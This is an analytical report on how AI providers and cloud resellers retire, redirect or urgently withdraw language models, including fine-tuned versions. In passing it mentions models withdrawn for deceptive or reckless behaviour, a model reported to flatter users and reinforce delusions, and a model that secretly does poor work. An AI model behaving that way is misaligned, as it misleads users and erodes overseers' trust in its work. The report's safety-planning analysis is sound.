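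Customers also rely on behaviour they never asked for. A company that likes short paragraphs may not mention them in its prompt if the old model writes them anyway, and it can't easily test a new version for a requirement that nobody has written down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how well three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met individual requirements when the prompt stated them and when it did not. The newer version did worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to write answers that readers could skim.

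Testing takes time. Tripathi and colleagues at Tursio took a couple of months to change models for the first time. They then settled on a routine of running a set of tests, rewriting the prompts that failed and repeating until everything passed. This cut the work to a couple of weeks, about a quarter of Anthropic's notice period.

Casey and colleagues at Verint, where more than a dozen products use language models, needed to replace Claude 3 Haiku. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic graders were. The best grader accepted about 38% of the wrong answers in the company's own test set, so the team had to allow for its errors when comparing models. They chose two replacements because no single model met their needs for price, regional availability and file reading. The prompt caused less trouble than they expected. They tried several ways of adapting it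 for Nova 2 Lite, one of the new models, and none was clearly better than the original.

### What gets worse when the average improves

A customer who looks only at a new model's overall score can miss the tasks on which it does worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. Because models do not always give the same answer, a single failure is weak evidence. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely cause. To check this method, they ran 1,000 shuffles of the labels showing which model had given which answer. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the method found no reliable changes.

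On a 300-prompt test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It was reliably better on 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. A business that depended on one of those 25 would have been worse off after upgrading, despite the higher overall score.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on the same test by 3.9 points. When Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences, the drop shrank to 0.04 points. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the change mattered mainly to software that needs an exact format. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so a customer with easier tasks should expect fewer changes.

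The size of the damage also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the grades with human ones. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a different prompt that split the grading into a list of questions, the same replacement raised the share on both sets.

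Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% under the first prompt when GPT-5 Mini replaces GPT-4o Mini. They describe this as the share of the old model's correct grades that the new one lost, but that is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. If a model is right 58% of the time and loses 28% of its correct grades, its accuracy falls by at most 16 points, and here it fell by more than 20. The rate makes sense as a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. By the same measure, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong. A provider that needs customers to move quickly will therefore usually do less damage if it can offer a closely related model that does not share the flaw.

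Replacing the model may not remove all of its behaviour. AI agents often work on a task over many sessions and keep a record of what they have done, which the replacement model reads. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to pick up the old one's habits, such as how it worded searches and whether it checked its work. A strong model did worse when it took over from a weak one than when it did the whole task itself.

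Summarising the old record before handing it over reduced this effect. When the larger model Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9% with a summary. Choi and colleagues studied ordinary working habits, so their results don't show that a dangerous tendency would spread in the same way. But a provider that withdraws a model for deceptive or reckless behaviour should probably advise customers to summarise or discard the model's working records.

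### Three ways to speed up the move

A provider that cannot wait for customers to finish testing can point an alias to a different model, interrupt access to the old model, or forward the old model's requests to a new one.

Moving an alias is the gentlest method, but it reaches only customers who use one. It can also move them to a less stable model. In January 2026, Google pointed `gemini-pro-latest` at a preview model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Five weeks later, it announced that it would shut down that preview in 11 days, less than the two weeks' notice that Kim lists as Google's minimum for previews.

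A provider can also switch the old model off for short, announced periods before the final date. Software companies call these interruptions brownouts, though none of the three providers' retirement policies mentions them. A brownout affects the running program, so a customer can notice it without reading an email, and can still switch back to normal service while making repairs. But each brownout breaks working products, including those of customers who were already preparing to move. Brownouts would also go unnoticed in programs that hide errors, like the dog-breed app. Kim suggests a milder version, a warning attached to every answer from a deprecated model, although somebody still has to look for it.

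Forwarding requests to a new model is the fastest of the three. No requests reach the old weights, and most programs keep running. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning. Customers who had pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash got a different model under the same name. Anthropic could not do this without breaking its promise of fixed weights.

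The new model also has to accept the old requests. Google began forwarding Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, although the newer model does not support some of the older one's settings. From 15 December it will forward Gemini 4 Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon, which accepts the same requests at the same price per token (a word or part of a word). Releasebot reproduces Google's warning that Carbon may still cost more and respond more slowly, because it can use more tokens for thinking. A program that times out after 30 seconds could start to fail even though its requests have not changed.

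Forwarding requests to another model can look like fraud if nobody tells the customer. Vercel, a company that gives developers access to many providers' models through one service, sent requests for the retired Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer who noticed worse test results complained in a forum thread titled *Does Vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* Vercel replied that many customers relied on the model and that it had wanted to keep their apps running. It promised to email customers about such changes in future.

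### When a sudden swap does more harm than the flaw

This evidence supports a serious objection to withdrawing a model quickly. A new model can make mistakes that the old one did not, and customers who have had no time to test it will discover them in live products. If the flaw is mild, an abrupt change could hurt more people than the flaw would.

The provider has to compare the two harms. Suppose the flaw causes an average harm *h* on each day the model stays in use, and the usual notice period is *n* days. Skipping the notice causes extra harm *s*, from outages and untested answers. An immediate swap is better than full notice if

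*h* × *n* > *s*.

With the same *h* and *s*, a six-month notice period brings about three times the exposure of a 60-day one, so a provider that promises six months should be more willing to cut it short. It could shorten the notice instead of cancelling it. Two weeks would let a customer with a routine like Tursio's finish testing, with less than a quarter of the exposure of 60 days. Kim's figures suggest that many other customers would not be ready even after 60 days, which weakens the case for making everyone wait. But Kim studied open-source projects, and large companies may plan further ahead. Banks and other regulated firms may need months just to get approval.

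The provider can reduce *s* by choosing how the old model stops. If a wrong answer could injure someone, as in software that checks drug doses, an error message is safer than an untested replacement, as long as staff can see the error and take over. For an app that drafts marketing emails, forwarding requests to the replacement is usually better, because a slightly odd email does little harm and an outage stops the work. A provider often does not know what each program does, so it would have to ask customers in advance which option they prefer.

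Replacing a model also harms people who simply liked the old one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after complaints. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming. On 29 January 2026, it gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, but it left the API version running.

Such complaints are evidence of what users lose when a model is replaced, but they can also be a symptom of the flaw. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o flattered its users and reinforced their delusions, and that the campaign to save it showed how well this worked. If the critic is right, the users most harmed by the model would be among those most opposed to losing it. A provider withdrawing a model for this kind of flaw should expect strong protests and not treat them as proof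 that the model is safe.

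## Getting cloud resellers to switch the model off

A provider can retire, redirect or interrupt a model on its own servers, but on Amazon Bedrock it has to ask AWS to do so. Other companies also resell the same model. So the provider first has to list every service that offers the model and which company runs it on each one.

### Which company runs each copy

Anthropic publishes retirement dates for the platforms it operates and leaves the other platforms to its partners. The table shows this division and, for comparison, the main places where customers buy OpenAI's models.

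| Where customers buy the model | Who runs it | Who sets the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
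| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, but under OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol |

Retirement dates on Microsoft Foundry are less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic runs Claude there, so its dates should apply, but Microsoft has published different ones. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed 19 October as the retirement date for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's date for Opus 4.1 was 5 August, 75 days earlier, and its date for Opus 4.5 is 22 January 2027, 95 days later. Both models were still previews on Foundry in June, and Microsoft sometimes extends the dates of previews. Even so, a customer who planned around Microsoft's list could have lost Opus 4.1 sooner than expected.

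Anthropic emails retirement notices only to users of its own API, so customers who get the model through a cloud company may have to rely on that company's notices. On Foundry, Microsoft emails the owner of the customer's subscription.

Anthropic's own information about its partners can also be out of date. Its *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists the Claude models Bedrock offers. In November 2026, the list already included the new Claude Fable 5.2 but still showed Claude Sonnet 4 as deprecated, although AWS had retired it on 14 October.

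Some customers use several platforms at once. Anthropic points out that its API, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock have separate computing capacity, so a program can switch to another platform when one fails. This protects against outages but could undermine a withdrawal. If Anthropic disabled a flawed model on its own platforms while AWS was still serving it, such programs could treat the shutdown as an outage and switch to Bedrock. To prevent this, Anthropic would need AWS to disable the model at the same time or first.

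### Resellers further down the chain

Databricks and Snowflake, which help businesses store and analyse data, offer models from Anthropic and other providers inside their own products. They too set their own retirement dates for these models.

Under Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, a model retires 30 or 90 days after Databricks deprecates it. Until then, only customer workspaces that used the model in the 30 days before the deprecation announcement can use it. Databricks set Claude Sonnet 4's retirement for 9 October 2026, 116 days after Anthropic's retirement date and five days before AWS's.

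When a provider gives Databricks less notice than Databricks has promised its own customers, Databricks tries to cover the remaining weeks by redirecting requests to a similar model. For example, it scheduled a redirection from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26 March to 7 June 2026. Redirection could also help in an emergency, but Databricks does it only if the new model costs the same and accepts the same requests. The new model is therefore usually the next minor version, which may well have the same flaw.

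Other resellers have stopped offering a model before its provider did. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled Claude Opus 4's removal for 1 May, 45 days before Anthropic's own date and 17 days after Anthropic announced the model's retirement. Snowflake planned to drop Claude Sonnet 4 on 19 May, but only from certain products, including its coding tool Cortex Code. Anthropic would therefore have had to ask about each product separately to find out whether Snowflake had withdrawn Sonnet 4.

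The German IT company T-Systems retires models even earlier. Its *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, although Anthropic does not expect to retire any of them before June 2027. T-Systems recommends a newer Claude model in place of each, so this looks like a routine catalogue update.

Coding tools are easy to overlook in the inventory because their brand can mislead people about who runs the model. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers can set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to use the copy of the model on Bedrock. AWS then runs the model, so a programmer using Codex this way might notice nothing if OpenAI removed GPT-6 Astra from its own API.

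The provider may not know about some resellers, because a business can buy access to the model from a cloud company and build it into its own product. Only the cloud company would see that customer's account.

### How each cloud retires a model

AWS applies one of two sets of rules to a model on Bedrock, depending on when it launched the model there. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched before 7 September 2026, which stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months. AWS retires them in these steps.

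1. AWS declares the model "legacy", its word for deprecated, and announces an end date at least six months away. New customers can no longer start using it.
2. An existing customer who doesn't use the model for 15 days may lose access.
3. After at least three months, the model enters a phase called extended access, in which the provider may raise the price.
4. On the end date or soon after, AWS removes the model and requests fail. AWS does not move anyone to a newer model. A customer can keep access only through a private arrangement with the provider.

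The 15-day rule could cut off a program that runs only once a month, such as one that prepares accounts. It probably removes little traffic, since idle customers send none, but it stops some forgotten programs from using the model again months later.

Extended access gives the provider some influence over a platform it does not run. Anthropic cannot choose the day AWS removes a Claude model, but it can raise the model's price in the last months. The increase puts the most pressure on heavy users, whose bills grow the most. Extended access does not help in an emergency, because the higher price cannot start until three months after AWS declares the model legacy.

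For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* replaces this with a simpler scheme. Most models have a legacy period of six months and the rest have 45 days, and customers can look up which applies on the model's information page. The 15-day rule and the private arrangements remain, but the extended-access phase does not. The 45-day period is shorter than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises on its own platforms, so Bedrock customers may sometimes have less time to move than Anthropic's direct customers.

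Microsoft instead sets a retirement date when it releases a model on Foundry, normally 18 months after launch. In July 2025, it typically set the date one year after launch, and some models still get a year. In the June 2026 schedule, GPT-5 had 18 months and GPT-5.5 had 12.

A Foundry model goes through up to five stages: preview, general availability, legacy, deprecated and retired. Under the 18-month schedule, Microsoft closes the model to new customers after 12 months. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. It emails customers at least 60 days before retirement, or 30 days for a preview model.

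On the retirement date, Microsoft automatically upgrades most customers to the replacement, region by region. The two main exceptions are customers with reserved capacity (a "provisioned deployment"), who have to move themselves, and other customers who choose the `NoAutoUpgrade` setting, which prevents the upgrade. Requests to the old version fail after retirement, so these customers can have outages, but they can't keep using a flawed model.

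An automatic upgrade can give customers a model they had little chance to test. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved customers with Standard deployments, which process requests within one region, from two older versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment in any region before then, so customers who had to keep their data in one region may have had no suitable way to try it.

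Microsoft's recommended replacement can also be short-lived. In June 2026, its schedule listed GPT-4.1 mini as the replacement for GPT-4o mini, which was due to retire on 1 October. GPT-4.1 mini was due to retire on 14 October, so customers who followed the advice would have had to move again 13 days later.

Microsoft uses the word "deprecated" in two ways, which could mislead customers who check a model's status automatically. In its documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers. In the API that reports a model's status, `Deprecated` means the model has stopped working, and `Deprecating` means it still works.

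Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives dates for each Claude model that Google runs instead of a general notice period. As of June 2026, it listed six Claude models. Google had allowed about six months between deprecation and shutdown for five of them, during which only existing customers could use them. It had allowed 32 days for the sixth, Claude 3 Opus.

### How far apart the dates are

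On 14 April 2026, AWS and Anthropic both announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4. Users of Anthropic's API had 62 days to move, and most Bedrock users had 183. The model therefore ran on Bedrock for 121 days after Anthropic stopped serving it.

The table compares the provider's date with the reseller's for this and other models. If a reseller's dates vary by region, the table lists the region. The Azure dates are from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and Foundry is part of it.

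| Model | Provider's date | Reseller's date | Reseller compared with provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 494 days later |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Google-managed, 23 August 2026 | 125 days later |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 221 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Bedrock, 14 October 2026 | 121 days later |
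| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 | 156 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 129 days later |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Azure, 6 February 2027 | 57 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Azure, 14 October 2026 | 92 days earlier |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 | Azure, 1 October 2026 | 105 days earlier |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | Google-managed, 1 August 2025 | 157 days earlier |

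AWS can take much longer to withdraw a model from the last few Bedrock regions than from the rest. It stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku in its main US and European regions on 10 September 2026, but scheduled the model's withdrawal in Canada for 27 November. The longest delay was for Claude 3 Sonnet, which AWS planned to keep in Canada for 16 months after Anthropic retired it in July 2025.

In these last regions, AWS also moved faster than its policy suggests. For models of this age, it promises at least six months between declaring a model legacy and the end date. In Canada, it declared Claude 3 Haiku legacy on 15 October 2026, 43 days before the end date, and in five other regions the period was 31 to 34 days. Customers in these regions may have expected the change, because AWS had declared the model legacy in its main regions in March, but the six-month minimum is evidently a commercial promise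 and not a technical limit.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic has retired Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, but Bedrock customers can still use both. If someone found a serious flaw in either model now, Anthropic would depend on AWS and other resellers to switch it off. It might also have to adapt its classifiers for a model that its staff no longer supported.

Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on Azure, planned to stop serving two older ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, earlier than OpenAI. In June, Microsoft's schedule had both ending in the first half of October 2026. The news site news.baeke.info (2026) reported on 7 September that GPT-4o was still due to end on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the end of either model on its own API until 14 October, and it will keep serving them until January.

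Microsoft counts the time to a model's retirement from its launch (12 or 18 months), whereas OpenAI counts from the day it announces the retirement. A model that stays popular can therefore remain available from OpenAI after Azure retires it, while one that OpenAI replaces quickly, such as GPT-5, can last longer on Azure.

Shutdown dates for the same model can differ widely even within one reseller. Microsoft is due to keep GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027 on Azure Government, its separate cloud for the US government. That is a year after the date for Microsoft's ordinary customers and nine months after OpenAI's own date.

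Customers find this confusing. In February, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum about the retirement of GPT-4o, hoping to switch models before a live product went down. According to the accepted answer, OpenAI's date of 13 February applied only to ChatGPT, and the Azure date was 31 March.

Microsoft also changes its retirement dates. In March, Lu (2026) asked on the same forum which retirement date for GPT-5-chat was correct, and a Microsoft moderator tentatively gave 15 April. By June, the schedule showed 29 June. In February, Microsoft gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and it has since moved that date to 1 October 2027. Microsoft tells customers that retirement dates are "not extendable", but this evidently means only that a single customer cannot get an extension.

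These gaps come from planned retirements, in which a longer period helps customers and nobody has asked for speed, so they do not measure how fast a cloud company could act in an emergency. They still matter for flaws the provider considers too mild for an emergency withdrawal, because customers of a slower reseller stay exposed to those flaws for longer.

### What a provider can demand in an emergency

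Contracts between model providers and cloud companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders have to judge from the terms that cloud companies publish for their customers. These terms show what a company could do without breaking a promise to those customers.

The terms for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock are the clearest. AWS applies OpenAI's notice period to this model, including OpenAI's exceptions for safety and compliance, and does not promise to keep it until a set date. If OpenAI decided to retire the model faster because of a flaw, AWS could remove it early without breaking its commitments to customers.

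AWS made a firmer promise for GPT-6 Astra that the model will stay on Bedrock until at least 8 September 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lifecycle rules that apply to it contain no safety exception. Such an exception could matter most for Astra, which AWS calls OpenAI's most capable model.

AWS would probably not insist on six months if OpenAI told it that Astra was dangerous. Continuing to sell the model after such a warning would hurt its reputation and could expose it to lawsuits, and its general terms of service may allow a faster removal. The promise could still cause delay, because a large customer could cite it to ask for more time, and AWS's lawyers might want to settle whether early removal was allowed before anyone removed the model.

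Even the terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, which allow a shorter notice period, set no deadline for AWS to act after OpenAI asks it to withdraw the model. OpenAI could decide to withdraw the model today and still have to wait for AWS to confirm the request, warn customers and remove the model from each region.

Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on Foundry at short notice if someone finds "compliance or security issues" in it. OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to use this right or rely on the two companies' private contract. A jailbreak that helps people break into computers is plainly a security issue, but the phrase may not cover a model that flatters vulnerable users or secretly does poor work.

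Automatic upgrades should make an emergency retirement less disruptive on Foundry than on Bedrock, where customers have to change their programs themselves. But Microsoft needs a replacement model to move customers to, and it normally chooses one only in the last few months of a model's life. If a model turned out to be flawed soon after launch, Microsoft would have to choose a replacement quickly or let customers' requests fail.

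Anthropic can stop serving Claude on Foundry without waiting for Microsoft, which classifies it as a "Non-Microsoft Product" that customers subscribe to through Azure's marketplace. Microsoft also tells customers that access to the Claude Mythos models is solely at Anthropic's discretion, so they have little ground to object if Anthropic ends it.

Customers of Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy when they sign up, so Anthropic has a direct contract with them. On Bedrock, Anthropic would need AWS's cooperation to switch the model off, even if its contract clearly gave it the right to a shutdown.

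Resellers sometimes waive their normal schedules for withdrawing a model. When Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under a government order in June 2026, the clouds lost the models too. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the shutdown as a warning to investors that the government could shut down the company's product. A provider with only its own test results, however, may need time to convince a reseller, especially if the evidence is too sensitive to share widely.

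Providers could settle much of this in advance. The terms for GPT-6.1 Sol are a good starting point for every model, but a provider would also want a deadline in hours and a person at the reseller who can approve a shutdown at night. The contract should require the cloud company to pass the shutdown order on to any companies that resell the model through it. If a provider privately agrees to let a customer use a model after its end date, it can include a right to cancel in that agreement.

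## Withdrawing models that customers have fine-tuned

Even after every reseller has removed a flawed model from its catalogue, its weights may still be running in customers' fine-tuned models. The provider has to find these models too, then decide whether to switch them off with the base model or leave them running while customers train replacements.

### Why a fine-tuned model needs its base

A common way to fine-tune a large model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, to go with them. A model's weights come in large tables called matrices. For each matrix *W* that LoRA adapts, the fine-tuned model instead uses

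*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a table the same size as *W*, but the two matrices together hold only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. The 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank makes the adapter larger and lets it change the model in more ways.

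The adapter contains only corrections to *W*. If an entry in *W* is 0.50 and should be 0.60 for the customer's task, training moves the matching entry of *BA* towards 0.10. In a different model, the entry in that position might be −0.30 and do a different job, so adding 0.10 to it would not be useful.

*Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models on phones, reports that a rank-16 adapter for the small model Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes. The base model has 1.7 billion parameters and would take up about 3.4 gigabytes at the same precision. One copy of the base can serve many adapters, which makes them cheap to host, but removing that copy disables all of them at once.

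A newer base model may lack the layers or matrices that an old adapter attaches to. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* examined, the new model had fewer layers, and three-quarters of them used a different design with different matrices. Its token vocabulary was also larger and numbered differently.

Full fine-tuning changes the model's own weights instead of adding an adapter. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), this usually means saving a new file about as large as the original model for each task. Because that file contains everything the fine-tuned model needs, a customer's copy will keep working after the provider deletes the original. If the file is on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, that company can switch off the fine-tuned model, but it has to do so separately from deleting the original.

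Some customers use one model's answers to train another, which is called distillation. Microsoft sells tools for this on its cloud. In May, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced early access to a distillation service for Gemini. The new model has its own weights, so it keeps working after the provider retires the original, and it may have learned the original's flaw from the answers. The provider would have little chance of finding these models unless it had kept a record of who used the answers for training.

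### What each company does when the base retires

OpenAI has the simplest rule. It shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI has made exceptions in the past. In a forum thread started by Ash_Alliants, *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, another user noted that OpenAI's documentation had exempted fine-tuned versions of two GPT-3.5 snapshots shut down in September 2024. The company can evidently keep a base model running for fine-tuning customers after closing it to everyone else. The current rule is safer for a flawed model because a single decision covers both the base model and its fine-tuned versions.

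Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases. It first stops customers from training new ones, and later stops running existing ones. Under its June 2026 schedule, GPT-4o was due to retire on Azure on 1 October 2026, but fine-tuned versions can run until 1 October 2027. That is 260 days after OpenAI shuts down its own fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

Microsoft announced this extra year in May 2025. One of its employees, davevoutila (2025), explained in *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* that some customers would not have time to retrain and evaluate their models in the few months before GPT-4o retired. The extension is free and automatic. Customers can also move their fine-tuned models to more regions and send them more traffic during the extra year, so use of the old weights could grow after Microsoft retires the base model.

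In February 2026, Microsoft also gave existing customers more time to train new versions. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that hundreds of customers had fine-tuned versions of these models and that their total use was in the trillions of tokens, an average of at least two billion tokens per customer. A withdrawal would affect a small number of heavy users, each of whom Microsoft could contact directly.

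The extra year suits a routine retirement, but it would be a mistake for a model with a serious flaw. Microsoft can retire a model early over compliance or security issues, but it does not specify whether this right covers fine-tuned versions of a base model it has already retired. That would be worth settling before an emergency.

On Amazon Bedrock, customers can keep using a fine-tuned model while its base is in the legacy period and can set up new pay-per-use deployments of it, but they can't start new fine-tuning jobs on that base. AWS tells them to move to another model before the base's end date, because requests fail after that.

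The ban on new training stops customers from building more models on a base that will soon be withdrawn. If the base is flawed, the ban also stops them from repairing the models they have. On Bedrock, a customer could not add a few hundred examples of safe behaviour and retrain once the legacy period had begun.

Google's rule is harder to establish. According to Google Cloud's lifecycle page as of March 2026, Google blocks new tuning one month before it retires a model, but the page did not mention models that customers had already tuned. The best evidence is a 2025 email to customers, which a user posted in *Vertex*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum. It listed the fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 among the models to be discontinued, with the same dates as their base models. It did not list fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash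 001. The user asked about those, and the reply only suggested checking the release notes.

Cristobal, in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, found that Google's console gave a tuned model the same expiry date as its base, 5 February 2026. Customers should therefore assume that a tuned Gemini model expires with its base, though they would have less to guess if Google published the rule. Google now forwards requests for some retired models to newer ones, but this would not preserve a customer's training.

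| Platform | When training on the base ends | When existing fine-tuned models stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 January 2027 at the latest, for every base | With the base |
| Microsoft Foundry | For existing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 customers, at least six months after the base retires | A year after the base retires, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | At the start of the base's legacy period | On the base's end date |
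| Google Cloud | One month before the base retires | With the base, judging by past cases |

### When there is nothing newer to fine-tune

Customers can usually replace a withdrawn model with its successor, but those who fine-tuned it need a successor that the provider lets them fine-tune, and there may not be one.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so models that customers fine-tune from them in the last week will work for about two weeks at most.

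OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both models, but it offers these customers no way to repeat their fine-tuning on Luna after 6 January. Early in 2026, Ash_Alliants complained that customers could not fine-tune GPT-5. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that the only options left were GPT-4.1 models and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, and asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Another customer replied that OpenAI would probably give six months' notice before shutting down the GPT-4.1 models, but in October OpenAI gave 92 days' notice.

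These customers will also have to test their replacements without OpenAI's testing service, Evals, which was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI directs them to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

Google's customers had the opposite problem, because the replacement Gemini 3 models existed but Google did not yet offer fine-tuning for any of them. In spring 2026, a business whose fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro were due to stop on 17 June asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* what it could move to. On 20 May, Google released a limited preview of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model.

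Google then postponed the shutdown. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer gave the new date as 17 October and asked again about fine-tuning. Google Cloud made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October. All three were from the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite lines, so a customer with a fine-tuned Pro model still had no direct successor. Fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November, 79 days after the model's general release. A provider that had to withdraw an older model during such a gap could offer fine-tuning customers its newest model, but they could not yet fine-tune it.

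Even when customers can fine-tune the new model, it may lack a feature they need. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer explained that its fine-tuned model processed large batches of requests, which tuned Gemini 3 models did not support according to Google's documentation. The customer had also found that Google gave 20 October 2026 as the base model's retirement date on one page but said on another that it had not announced a date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that its data had to stay in Canada. Google began running Gemini 3.8 Flash there on 9 November, but when it released fine-tuning for that model later that month, it listed only US, EU and global locations for running the tuned models.

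Customers without a successor model can put more instructions and examples in their prompts, or take their training data to another company. Some will probably choose a model with downloadable weights, which protects them from losing the base model but also means that no developer can withdraw their copy.

### Moving the training to a new base

If the new base allows fine-tuning, the customer can train again. This works reliably but delays the move, especially for a company with many adapters (*ReLoRA*, 2026). Checking 50 adapters at two working days each would take 100 working days of staff time, while OpenAI's customers had 92 calendar days. Cristobal asked whether customers would have to pay for tuning again each time a base was discontinued, and with today's services they generally do.

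Retraining also requires the original training data, which may be gone. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as one reason retraining is often impractical. A customer may have deleted the data under its privacy rules or hired a contractor who never handed it over.

The new fine-tuned model may also be less accurate. *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives one customer's results on reading documents and extracting data from them.

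| Base model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% |

Moving from the older fine-tuned model to the newer one would have raised the error rate from 1% to 3.5%, and by the customer's figures, the newer model's output price was about six times as high. The two models were equally accurate before fine-tuning, so testing them without it would not have revealed the difference. One customer's tests can't show how common this is, but they suggest that customers should fine-tune a replacement model before deciding whether to use it.

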